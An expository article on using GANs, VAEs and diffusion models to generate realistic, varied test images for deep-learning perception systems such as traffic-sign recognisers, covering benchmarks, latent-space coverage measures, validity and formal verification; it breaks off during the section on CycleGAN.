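# Generative models as sources of test images for deep-learning perception systems

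## Why tests of a traffic-sign recogniser need realistic and varied inputs

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. In a car with automated driving functions, it takes camera images, often with distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR), and outputs the positions of lanes and vehicles and the meaning of lights and signs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as one module in a chain that runs from sensing through perception and planning to control. The planning module works from perception's output, so a misread speed limit passes through the rest of the chain as if it were correct.

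Most perception systems today rely on deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on labelled examples. Engineers cannot establish by reading the code that such a network will recognise a stop sign in fog. They have to run it on images of stop signs in fog and count the errors. Because such photographs may be scarce, researchers since the late 2010s have also used generative models, which are neural networks that produce new images resembling their training images. The trained network being tested is called the *system under test*, and a program that produces new inputs meant to make it fail is called a *test input generator*.

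### The classifier and its benchmark

Sign recognition usually takes two steps. A detector finds the sign in the camera frame and draws a box round it, and a classifier then identifies the sign in the box. The classifier resizes the cropped image to a fixed number of pixels, passes it through layers of learned filters and outputs a score for each of its 43 classes. The softmax function turns the scores s₁ to s₄₃ into positive numbers that add up to one, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and the classifier picks the class with the largest pₖ. Unless the designers add a class for "none of these", it assigns one of the 43 signs to every image, even one that contains no sign.

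The number 43 comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), the standard collection of photographs for this task. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe recording about ten hours of daytime video on German roads in March, October and November 2010, and labelling 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They dropped every sign with fewer than 30 frames and every class with fewer than nine signs, then kept 30 evenly spaced frames of each remaining sign. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes, with some images only 15 pixels across. The benchmark therefore excludes 27 of the rarer classes and any sign that the camera, recording at 25 frames a second, caught for less than 1.2 seconds.

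A random split put 12,630 images into the test set. All 30 frames of one sign went to the same side of the split, because a network that had trained on some frames of a sign would have an easy time with the rest. Each physical sign occurs only once in the data, as the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the benchmark, points out. The test set therefore shows about 421 signs, or roughly ten per class.

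Neural networks do very well on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. In the 2011 competition, a committee of convolutional networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with an average of 98.84% for 32 people and 99.22% for the best of them. The top entry on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's leaderboard scored 99.71%.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy on a test set is a weighted average, A = Σ pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of test images taken under condition i (fog, say) and aᵢ is the accuracy on those images. If one image in a hundred shows fog and the network gets half of the foggy ones wrong, those errors lower A by half a percentage point. If no image shows fog, A stays the same however well or badly the network performs in fog.

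The committee's overall accuracy of 99.46% hides a possible weakness on overexposed right-of-way signs. It made about 68 errors, and Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15% of them to one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The committee misread the half of that sign's frames that were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared. People have little trouble with this class because no other sign has its shape. One sign is not enough to show whether the committee fails on overexposed right-of-way signs in general.

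Experiments with photographs from other places and times of day suggest that the gaps matter. For *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) photographed signs at night in six districts of India and tested three recognisers on eight classes. Trained on daytime pictures alone, the recognisers correctly named 71.6%, 71.8% and 83.7% of the night signs. With an equal number of night images added to the training set, they correctly named 92.5%, 93.9% and 89.0%. Darkness may not explain the whole gain, because the added images came from the same cameras and districts as the test images, and the same physical sign can appear in several images.

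A study from the chip maker Qualcomm gives a cleaner comparison, though it concerns detection with camera and LiDAR together. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues trained a sign detector on driving data from 14 European countries. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, was 0.55 on that data and 0.38 on Qualcomm's own recordings from more than 60 countries. Both sets of vehicles carried the same sensors, but the scenes in front of the camera differed. After further training on Qualcomm's data, the detector reached 0.65 on Qualcomm's recordings, so they were not simply harder. Weather has a similar effect on detectors of general road objects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), YOLO11m lost about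 24% of its clear-weather score in rain and about as much in snow.

### Counting the combinations

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, has set out what a sign recogniser must cope with on the road. The list in BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* includes time of day, season, weather, reflections, partly hidden signs, and dirt or damage on the sign or the sensor. A test team could turn such a list into a plan. Suppose it chooses five lighting levels (bright sun, overcast, dusk, a lit street at night, an unlit road at night), four kinds of weather, five viewing angles, four states of wear and four sizes in the image. With 43 classes that makes

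43 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 68,800 combinations.

GTSRB's 12,630 test images fill at most about 12% of the plan, compared with 18% if every image fell into a different combination. They come from about 421 drives past a sign, and even the longest sequences lasted only about ten seconds. Wear cannot change in that time, and weather and lighting level hardly change, so each drive can supply at most 5 × 4 = 20 combinations of angle and size, or 8,420 for all the drives together. The 27,520 combinations with a night level are all empty.

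One image per combination would still be weak evidence. A network that fails on 1% of the images in some combination has a 99% chance of passing a test with one of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team needs about 300 images of that combination, and 300 for each of the 68,800 combinations comes to more than 20 million.

### Why more photographs do not solve it

Collections of that size exist. Qualcomm's has 142 million annotated objects, enough for an average of about 2,000 in every cell of the plan, but roads do not supply them evenly. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-1M, a dataset of more than 1.2 million images in 454 classes, compiled from public datasets and the internet. It has about 500 test images per class on average, but some classes have fewer than 40. Images of a rare sign in rare weather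 at a rare angle are rarer still, because the proportions roughly multiply.

A second weakness of photographs, which collecting more of them does not fix, is that they differ in many ways at once. As a car approaches a sign, the sign looks larger in the camera's images, but the larger views also have more motion blur, a sharper angle and a different background. When the network misreads one of them, the tester cannot tell from the photograph alone which of these differences caused the error. To find out, the tester needs two images of the same sign that differ in only one respect, and such pairs are rarely captured on the road.

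### Edited and assembled images

Editing gives the tester that second image. DeepXplore, a test input generator from 2017, made the edits automatically. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed photograph that all of them assign to the same class c. It then picks one network, j, and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction increases

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x).

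Here Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum runs over all the networks except j. The first two terms push network j's prediction away from the others'. The last term, fₙ(x), is the activation of a neuron that no earlier test image has activated, and it steers the search towards unused parts of the network. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The search stops when the networks disagree, which means at least one of them must be wrong, even though nobody has labelled the image.

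Without constraints, this procedure produces noise, so DeepXplore allows only a few kinds of edit: brightening or darkening the whole image, adding one small patch, or scattering small squares. Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, ran the method on GTSRB with three small networks that scored 88.6%, 90.7% and 91.8% on the test photographs. On images with added patches and dots, made from 1,000 seeds, the same networks scored 23.8%, 58.6% and 57.1%. Because the method kept those images for the networks' disagreement on them, the lower scores show that failures are easy to find near ordinary photographs, but do not estimate how often a car would encounter one. Gao and Han also note that some images from this kind of search make no sense in reality. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning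 Produce Invalid Inputs*, argue that pixel edits suit tests against a deliberate attacker, since little other than a faulty camera would cause similar damage on the road.

The alternative is to specify the changes expected on the road. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, a case study that involved the BSI. They trained two GTSRB networks, with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%, and subjected the test photographs to noise, rotation, shifts, scaling, blur and changes of colour and brightness, each within a fixed range. Their *robustness score* is the share of correctly classified images for which the network's answer stays correct under every change tried within the range.

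Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, brightness and hue. Other results were much worse, and test accuracy did not predict them. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, the less accurate network was robust on about half of the images and the more accurate one on virtually none. Scores also fell sharply with stickers at varying positions on the sign, and with a finer brightness test that lightened some parts of the image and darkened others, as real shadows and reflections do. Combined changes did more harm than single ones. Robustness was 94.7% for shifts and 93.0% for scaling, but 85.5% for the two together, below the roughly 88% expected if the two kinds of failure were independent. A team that tests one condition at a time will miss some of the failures that a plan like the 68,800 combinations is meant to catch.

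The weak point of the altered images is their realism. Berghoff and colleagues chose the changes to reflect road conditions, but did not measure how closely the results resemble camera images. The resemblance must be poor for some conditions, such as night. Signs have a retroreflective coating that sends a headlamp's light straight back towards the car, so at night a sign can shine out of a black background, with glare and sensor noise around it. Turning down the brightness of a daytime photograph instead darkens the sign along with the street.

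A tester can also assemble a picture from parts instead of altering a photograph. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) pasted cars onto photographs of roads. They set three numbers between 0 and 1 for each picture: the car's position from left to right, its distance and the contrast. The program shrank the car towards the vanishing point as the distance grew. Using one background and one car model, they generated pictures from 1,000 settings spread evenly over the range and ran two detectors, SqueezeDet and Yolo, on them. SqueezeDet had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right, and Yolo had one for cars on the far left. Finding this pattern with unplanned photographs would have taken more work. The blind spots may not exist for real cars, because a pasted car lacks the light and shadow of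 its new surroundings.

### Validity, realism and the right label

An artificial test image can fail in several distinct ways, and the literature has separate words for them.

Riccio and Tonella call an input *valid* if a person can confidently label it with one of the task's classes. Ordinary software often checks for invalid input, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number, but an image classifier has no such check. Suppose a generator is meant to produce a worn speed-limit sign in heavy rain but produces a red ring around a grey smear. No driver could read it, yet the classifier will still assign it a class, and nobody can say whether that class is right or wrong.

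*Realism* is how closely an image resembles what the camera would record in use. A clear "no entry" sign lit as if at noon against a midnight sky is valid, since anyone can name it, but no car's camera will ever record such a scene. If the network misreads it, the engineers may spend weeks fixing a fault that cannot occur in use. The reverse case is also common. Mishra and Lone put 1,773 signs into a class called "unknown" because blur, glare, small size or an obstacle had made them impossible to assign. These images are fully realistic, since they are real photographs, but they are not valid. Validity is also a matter of degree, because how confidently a person can label a sign depends partly on how many pixels it has. Speed-limit signs accounted for more than 70% of the human errors on GTSRB, mostly where low resolution had blurred the digits.

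*Label preservation* means that the image still shows the class it was meant to show. A generator might alter a photograph of a "30" sign until the open side of the 3 closes into an 8, producing a legible, realistic image of the wrong sign. The test would then record a failure if the system correctly answered "80" and a pass if it misread the sign as "30". Programmers can often prevent this when they code the changes by hand. Berghoff and colleagues mirrored only signs whose class survives mirroring, and Zhao and colleagues limited rotations and flips for each class when they enlarged TS-1M, so that directions, texts and numbers kept their meaning. Such rules work only when the effect of a change on the sign's meaning is known beforehand.

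Label preservation matters because of the *oracle problem*, the difficulty of knowing the correct answer for an input that nobody has labelled. Most test input generators reuse the seed's label and assume that a small change has left it correct. Comparing several networks avoids that assumption, but a disagreement shows only that at least one network is wrong, not which one, and Gao and Han found that the majority vote was sometimes wrong. People can label the images, but every image adds work. A wrong prediction counts as a *true misclassification* only if the image is valid and has kept its label, and studies with human judges have since measured how many generated "failures" meet both conditions.

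### How generative models produce images

Three families of generative model are common in this field. Each learns from real images and then produces new ones from random numbers.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the *generative adversarial network* (GAN) in 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes any image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training seeks the solution of

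min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real images x and the second over random z. The discriminator makes the sum larger by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator affects only the second term, and it makes that term smaller by producing images that D scores as real. The two networks take turns to improve. In the ideal case the process ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D can do no better than output ½ for everything. In practice it often stops short, and a generator may settle on a few kinds of image that score well, a fault known as mode collapse. For a test that needs variety this is a serious defect.

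A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns by compressing images and restoring them. An encoder reduces each image to a short list of means μᵢ and variances σᵢ². The program draws one random number for each pair, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers. Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a standard normal one:

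½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. Without it, the encoder could leave wide gaps between its codes, and codes from those gaps would decode to meaningless images. The penalty packs the codes together, so random draws from a normal distribution mostly decode to plausible images. VAE images tend to be blurry. A trained VAE also reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so several automatic validity checks (*validators*) use one.

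*Diffusion models* generate images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε to give xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε, with more noise at each later step t until almost nothing of the image is left. A network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict ε, with squared error as the loss. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise. It can also start with a half-noised photograph, which keeps the layout but changes the details. Many text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion, run this process on the compressed codes of an autoencoder to save computation.

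The space of these short codes is the *latent space*. A GAN for sign images may turn 100 numbers into several thousand pixels, and a small change in those numbers usually changes the picture gradually, from one plausible sign to a similar one. Random changes to the pixels themselves almost never turn one plausible sign into another. But the individual latent numbers seldom correspond to named properties such as fog or viewing angle, so a tester who wants fog may have to search for it. *Conditioning* adds named controls. The model is trained on images paired with descriptions, and afterwards it generates images to match a description that the user gives. The description can be a class number, a sentence, or a label map, which marks what each region of the picture should contain. It can also be a rendered scene or a photograph, in which case the task is called *image-to-image translation*.

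A generator can thus produce test images that are both realistic and varied. Its training objective penalises images that differ from real ones, and its inputs are numbers or words that the tester can set, repeat and change one at a time. In principle, the program can show the same "30" sign in sun and in fog with nothing else changed, then generate images for the combinations of conditions in the test plan that still have none.

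Riccio and Tonella note that the quality of a generator's output depends strictly on its training set. A generator trained only on GTSRB has no night photographs to learn from, so pictures of unlit roads must come from another collection. A realistic image can also have the wrong label. If a generator turns a "30" sign into an "80", a discriminator that receives only the picture will still give it a high score, because it looks exactly like a photograph of an "80" sign.

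## Measuring how much of the input range a generated test suite covers

The plan of 68,800 combinations is built from named conditions such as dusk and rain. A generator's latent variables have no names, but they have a known distribution, so a tester can divide their ranges into cells and count how many cells a test suite reaches. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) first proposed this in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*. The manifold is a surface with few dimensions inside the huge space of possible pixel patterns. Real images are thought to lie close to such a surface, and the latent space of a VAE serves as a map of it.

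### Cells in the latent space

Their measure is *k-section manifold combination coverage*. Take a VAE with κ latent variables and cut the range of each into k sections of equal probability. With a standard normal distribution and k = 3, the cuts fall at −0.43 and 0.43. One section from each variable makes a cell, so there are k^κ cells. The encoder turns a test image into κ means, which place the image in one cell. A suite has full coverage if every cell contains at least one of its images, and otherwise its coverage is

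(number of cells that contain a test image) / k^κ.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl later set the boundaries between sections so that each section holds an equal share of the training images.

Byun and Rayadurgam tested the measure on MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. They trained a VAE with eight latent variables and divided each variable into three sections, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. They then measured ten suites of 28,000 images, with each suite limited to a different digit. Each suite covered between 14% and 30% of the cells, and all ten together covered 84%. Neuron coverage, an older measure of the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates, was about 73% for each single-digit suite and for the combined suite, so a tester could not have used it to detect that nine of the ten digits were missing.

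The 60,000 MNIST training images filled only 88.8% of the 6,561 cells. If their codes followed the assumed distribution, almost none of the cells would be empty. Real codes are less evenly spread than assumed, and some cells may not correspond to any real digit.

A suite with a high coverage score does not necessarily find more failures. Byun and colleagues compared latent coverage with several neuron-based measures on nine networks. Suites chosen for latent coverage matched the expected mix of inputs better and found only slightly fewer failures, but the results for all the measures depended heavily on the dataset, the network and the settings. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and still listed the link between neuron-based coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

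### Covering pairs and triples

The number of cells grows very quickly. A generator of sign images with 16 latent variables and three sections each has

3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 cells

for every class, because a conditional generator takes the class as a separate input. The 43 classes of GTSRB together have 1.85 billion. Random sampling wastes many tests on top of that: 43 million random images of one class would leave about 37% of its cells empty.

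Combinatorial testing, a long-established method for ordinary software, requires the suite to contain every combination of values for any t variables, rather than for all κ. If each variable can take k values, there are C(κ, t) × kᵗ such combinations. For t = 2, 16 variables form 120 pairs, and with three values per variable each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, which gives 1,080 to cover. Each test covers one combination for every pair, or 120 in total, so the suite needs at least nine tests. The actual minimum is slightly higher because some repetition is unavoidable with 16 variables.

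A suite that covers every pair can still miss a failure that needs particular values of three variables at once. Pair coverage with three sections per variable is also too easy to reach, since a hundred random images have a better than 99% chance of achieving it. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, found that pair coverage levelled off early and chose triples with 20 sections per variable instead. For a VAE with 63 useful latent variables, that gives about 318 million triples, compared with more than 10⁸¹ cells in the full grid.

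Dola and colleagues also correct three other faults in the 2020 measure. A VAE often has more latent variables than it needs, and the encoder gives every image a value near zero in the spare ones. With three sections, a single spare variable limits coverage to about a third, so they leave spare variables out. They also exclude combinations outside the region where nearly all codes fall. Finally, because an encoder assigns a code to any picture, even pure noise, they first filter out images that differ too much from the training data.

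In one small example with white shapes on a black background, the VAE had five useful variables with four sections each, giving 20 sections to cover individually. The filter removed one of the four test images, which was entirely black, and the other three covered 11 sections, or 55%. The researchers then used the VAE's decoder to work backwards from the nine missing sections, and two new images were enough to cover them.

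### How CIT4DNN builds a suite

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, turned this into a test input generator that reaches full t-way coverage by construction. It works in six steps:

1. Train a VAE on images from the task and keep the useful latent variables.
2. Cut each variable into sections of equal probability, usually 20.
3. Choose how common or rare the test images should be, and convert that choice into distances from the centre of the latent space. With nine variables, 99% of codes lie between about 1.3 and 4.9 units from the centre, so codes closer in or further out are rare.
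4. Build a *covering array*, a table with one row per test and one column per latent variable, whose entries are sections. The program adds rows until every achievable combination of t sections has appeared. A constraint solver rules out rows whose cell does not touch the chosen range of distances.
5. Pick a random point in each row's cell. If the point lies outside the chosen range, the solver replaces it with one that satisfies both conditions.
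6. Decode the points into images.

Steps 4 and 5 make rare images easy to reach. Suppose there are two latent variables with four sections each, and the tester wants codes from a thin ring between 2.898 and 3.255 units from the centre, which holds 1% of the probability. The four cells around the centre do not touch the ring, so no row can use them. The program needs six rows to cover every section. One row combines the section from −0.67 to 0 with the section from 0.67 to 3.25. The random point drawn from that cell fell short of the ring, so the solver moved it to (−0.2, 3), which is 3.007 units from the centre.

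On MNIST, CIT4DNN needed 74 seconds and about 16,100 images to cover all triples in a region that contains roughly one in 10,000 codes. Random sampling produced 1.5 billion images in an hour. Of these, 158,000 fell in the region, and they covered 88% of the triples.

Dola and colleagues then compared rare images with ordinary ones. They had no labels, so they counted a fault whenever two networks trained for the same task disagreed. For the two steering tasks, a disagreement counted only if the networks steered in opposite directions and differed by a set margin. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

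| Images | Disagreement, central 99% of codes | Disagreement, rare codes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving (Udacity) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rare codes produced more disagreement on four of the five datasets. This partly answers the objection in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) that CIT4DNN may not expose a network's weaknesses because it targets rare inputs instead. But some of the extra disagreement may come from images that nobody could label. Dola and colleagues found CIT4DNN's images as realistic as random samples from the same VAE, but they made that comparison only for the central 99% of codes, and they expect images from codes too far from the center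 to stop resembling the training data.

Even the central images are questionable. The two house-number networks scored 96.0% and 95.7% on real test images, so they disagreed on at most 8.3% of them, yet they disagreed on 18.6% of the generated images. The extra disagreements could come from unusual but legitimate combinations found by the covering array or from unclear digits produced by the VAE, and counting disagreements cannot distinguish between these causes.

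### Proofs about every image a generator can produce

A network can pass the one test in a cell and fail on another image from the same cell. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem for one system by proving a property of all the images at once. The system steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network receives an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A fixed rule then uses these estimates to set the steering angle to φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

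Programs that prove properties of neural networks need an exact description of the possible inputs, and nobody can write down all the pixel patterns that look like a runway. A generator can serve as that description. Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables and produces a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels. They fed its output directly into the controller. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering angle, a problem small enough for existing proof methods.

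The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a program computes lower and upper bounds on the steering angle across all positions and headings in the cell and all allowed latent values. The equations of motion then give all the cells that the aircraft could reach one step later. A cell is safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so a cell that fails this test may still be safe. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. From headings within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

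An aircraft that obeys the equations of motion and starts in a safe cell is guaranteed to stay on the runway for every sequence of generated images whose latent values lie between −0.8 and 0.8, even if those values change at every step. Applying this guarantee to a real aircraft requires assuming that the equations are accurate and that the generator can produce every image the camera might record at each position and heading.

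The second assumption does not hold exactly. Four numbers cannot reproduce all the variation in 128 pixels, and Katz and colleagues did not expect the generator to match even its training images exactly. They measured how far each training image lies from the nearest generated one and used the distances to choose between generators. The proof does not cover an image that is merely close to a generated one, although a short distance is reassuring. They left adding pixel noise for future work. They also cut the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 because images near the edge had visible flaws. This excludes 36% of the original latent square from the proof, although their distance measure got only slightly worse.

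*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) extends the method to larger networks by computing tighter ranges. The second test system is a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The car's state is its distance to the obstacle and its speed, divided into 100 × 100 cells. A car about 60 metres away, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second, travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but if it starts at the edge of its cell, it enters the next one. If the program then treats that whole cell as reachable, it repeats the error at every step until the car appears to hit the obstacle.

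Cai and colleagues therefore joined several copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one large network, and rounded to whole cells only after two or three steps. For a convolutional controller, they proved none of the 10,000 cells safe when they rounded after every step, 384 when they rounded after every two steps, and 2,669 when they rounded after every three. Simulations showed that 3,463 cells were unsafe, which left 3,868 undecided. With control steps of 0.2 seconds, 3.5% of the cells remained undecided.

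The more complex of Cai and colleagues' two generators produces 24 times as many pixel values as the runway generator, but its images vary little. The proofs for the braking system confine each of the four latent variables to within 0.01 of zero, and the researchers say that wider ranges will require further improvements in scale. They also say that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. A corresponding proof for a sign recogniser would have the same limits. It would show that the score for "30" stays highest for every "30" sign a generator can draw within some range.

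### From latent coverage to conditions on the road

Even if a suite covers every pair of latent sections for every sign class, whether it covers fog and dusk depends on how the VAE has encoded them. Byun and Rayadurgam point out that nobody controls which feature a latent variable represents. A variable may mix several features or share a single feature with other variables. A tester who finds an empty section therefore cannot tell directly which photographs are missing, though decoding a few points from it may help. Text-guided generators reduce this problem because the tester names the condition in words.

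Sections of equal probability also hide rare conditions. With three sections, all values above 0.43 fall in the same section, so a suite can reach full coverage without any value above 1. If heavy fog corresponds to values above 2, it shares that section with weather that is much more common. With 20 sections, the last one starts at 1.64, which is better, but it still includes slightly more ordinary weather than fog.

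Some evidence suggests that latent coverage brings variety that people recognise. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a test input generator that works from features chosen by people, such as the brightness and slant of a digit. CIT4DNN's suite of ordinary and rare digits, generated in under two minutes, filled more of the grid formed by those features than the suite DeepHyperion-CS generated in an hour. Covering triples also gave more variety than covering pairs. However, digits have few features, and the comparison did not include weather or lighting.

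*Mode collapse* can also make latent coverage a misleading measure of image coverage. Katz and colleagues needed a simpler generator for their proof and trained two versions. One learned to copy the images of a larger GAN. The other was trained against a discriminator and ended up producing only views between the painted dashes of the centre line. Every latent value still gave an image, so a suite from this generator could cover all its latent cells without showing a dash. A proof that used this generator would not cover images with dashes either. The fault did show up in the distances to the training images, and Katz and colleagues used the other version.

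VAEs are less prone to mode collapse, but they can still miss much of their data. For each VAE in the CIT4DNN study, Dola and colleagues measured the percentage of test-set images that had a similar generated image, using a pretrained network to measure similarity. It was 90% for runway images and 75% for digits, but only 27% for simulated driving scenes. CIT4DNN still reached 100% triple coverage on the driving scenes, because triple coverage measures how much of the VAE's latent space is covered, not how much of the range of driving scenes.

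Comparing generated images with training images cannot reveal a condition that is missing from both. A VAE trained on GTSRB, for example, has no latent region for night, so full latent coverage would still leave the night combinations of the test plan empty. The filter in Input Distribution Coverage could also reject a real night photograph as too unlike the training data. The runway generator has the same weakness, since its images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

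A generator can fill some gaps, though, by combining conditions it has learned, but it cannot supply a condition absent from its training data. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) gives the example of photographs that show dogs only lying down facing right or standing facing left. A generator that has learned posture and direction separately can still produce a dog lying down facing left. Similarly, it might put the wear from one sign on another.

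### DeepWalk's argument about validity

Yuan and colleagues, who developed a test input generator called DeepWalk, also dispute that sampling from a learned distribution yields valid images. Images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, with no valid images in between. But a generator's latent space is continuous, so a path from a code for "4" to a code for "9" must pass through shapes that are neither. These in-between regions take up more of the latent space as more separate classes share it.

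Their lemma puts a ceiling on the share α of generated images that are valid:

α ≤ exp(−(D / 2L) × √(2 ln(Kβ))).

K is the number of separate manifolds, β is the share of them that the generated images cover, and D is the smallest distance between any two manifolds. L limits how much an image can change when its code moves by one unit. The lemma assumes that codes come from a normal distribution and that L exists. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-trained VAE or GAN.

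Yuan and colleagues conclude that validity becomes negligible for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and they show broken images from generators trained on it. But the size of the effect depends heavily on D / 2L. For a generator that covers every class, the ceiling is 12% for 10 classes, 6% for 43 and 2% for 1,000 if that ratio is 1, and 81%, 76% and 69% if it is 0.1. The number of classes matters much less, because it enters through the square root of a logarithm. A tester would have to estimate the ratio before applying the lemma to traffic signs. Many signs look alike, which makes D small and the ceiling high, but it also makes it easier for a "30" to turn into an "80", which the lemma would count as valid.

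One remedy, which Yuan and colleagues use, is to treat each manifold separately. With K = 1, the logarithm is zero and the ceiling rises to 100%. A generator conditioned on the class comes close to this. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues use such a generator, a conditional VAE, to search for failures. But a ceiling of 100% does not mean all the images are valid. Byun and Rayadurgam generated 300,256 digits with a conditional VAE to obtain 1,000 that their classifier got wrong. They inspected those 1,000 by hand and accepted 663. The rest were too confusing even for a person or had the wrong label. Most of the other 299,256 images may well have been fine, but a tester has to act on the apparent failures.

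Yuan and colleagues also discard the images that change most when their codes change slightly, because these are more likely to come from the borders between classes. They prove that this raises the share of valid images and reduces variety only slightly.

A third reply comes from work on SINVAD, one of the methods that Yuan and colleagues criticise. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* reports that the images SINVAD draws from a VAE agree well with people's sense of what is realistic. The two positions are compatible, at least for simple images, because Yuan and colleagues accept that a shared latent space works for MNIST. They object to using one for photographs of many very different things. Cropped traffic signs fall between these cases, since they have more classes than the digits but the classes differ far less than a dog and a car do.

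## Experiments that use GANs to make controlled scenes look real

The latent variables in the previous section have no names to show what each one changes in an image. A renderer, the program that draws a simulated scene, has named settings, such as the class of a sign, its angle to the camera or the position of the sun, but its images often look artificial. Several research groups have therefore used a rendered scene, a label map or a photograph to fix what the image contains, and a GAN to supply its appearance. As long as the content stays the same, the original label stays correct and nobody has to label the new image by hand.

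### Paired and unpaired translation

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, introduced pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs. Each pair consists of an input x, such as a label map, and the photograph y that belongs to it. The generator receives x and some random noise z. The discriminator receives x together with either the real photograph or the generated one, so it can reject a realistic street that does not fit the map. Training seeks the solution of

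min over G, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))] + λE[|y − G(x, z)|],

with λ = 100. The last term is the pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct photograph, and it keeps the large shapes in place. On its own it produces blurry images, so the discriminator checks small patches for sharp, realistic detail.

To test how well generated images match their label maps, Isola and colleagues generated street scenes from the maps of Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from European cities. They then ran the scenes through a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The network, trained on real photographs, agreed with the original map on 66% of the pixels, compared with 80% for real photographs. When they removed the loss term that compares the generated image with the real photograph and hid the map from the discriminator, agreement fell to 22%, because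 the generator produced almost the same street for every map.

The generator also learned to ignore the noise, so a given map produces nearly the same image every time. This makes a test repeatable, but any variety has to come from the input maps.

Matched pairs are often impossible to collect, since nobody can photograph the same traffic in sun and in snow. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) presented in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needs only two separate piles of images, X and Y. It trains a generator G from X to Y, a generator F from Y to X, and a discriminator for each pile. The discriminators only make the outputs look like members of the right pile, and infinitely many mappings would achieve that. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a *cycle-consistency loss*,

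E[|F(G(x)) − x|] + E[|G(F(y)) − y|],

with a weight of 10. It penalises any image that does not return to its starting point after a round trip.

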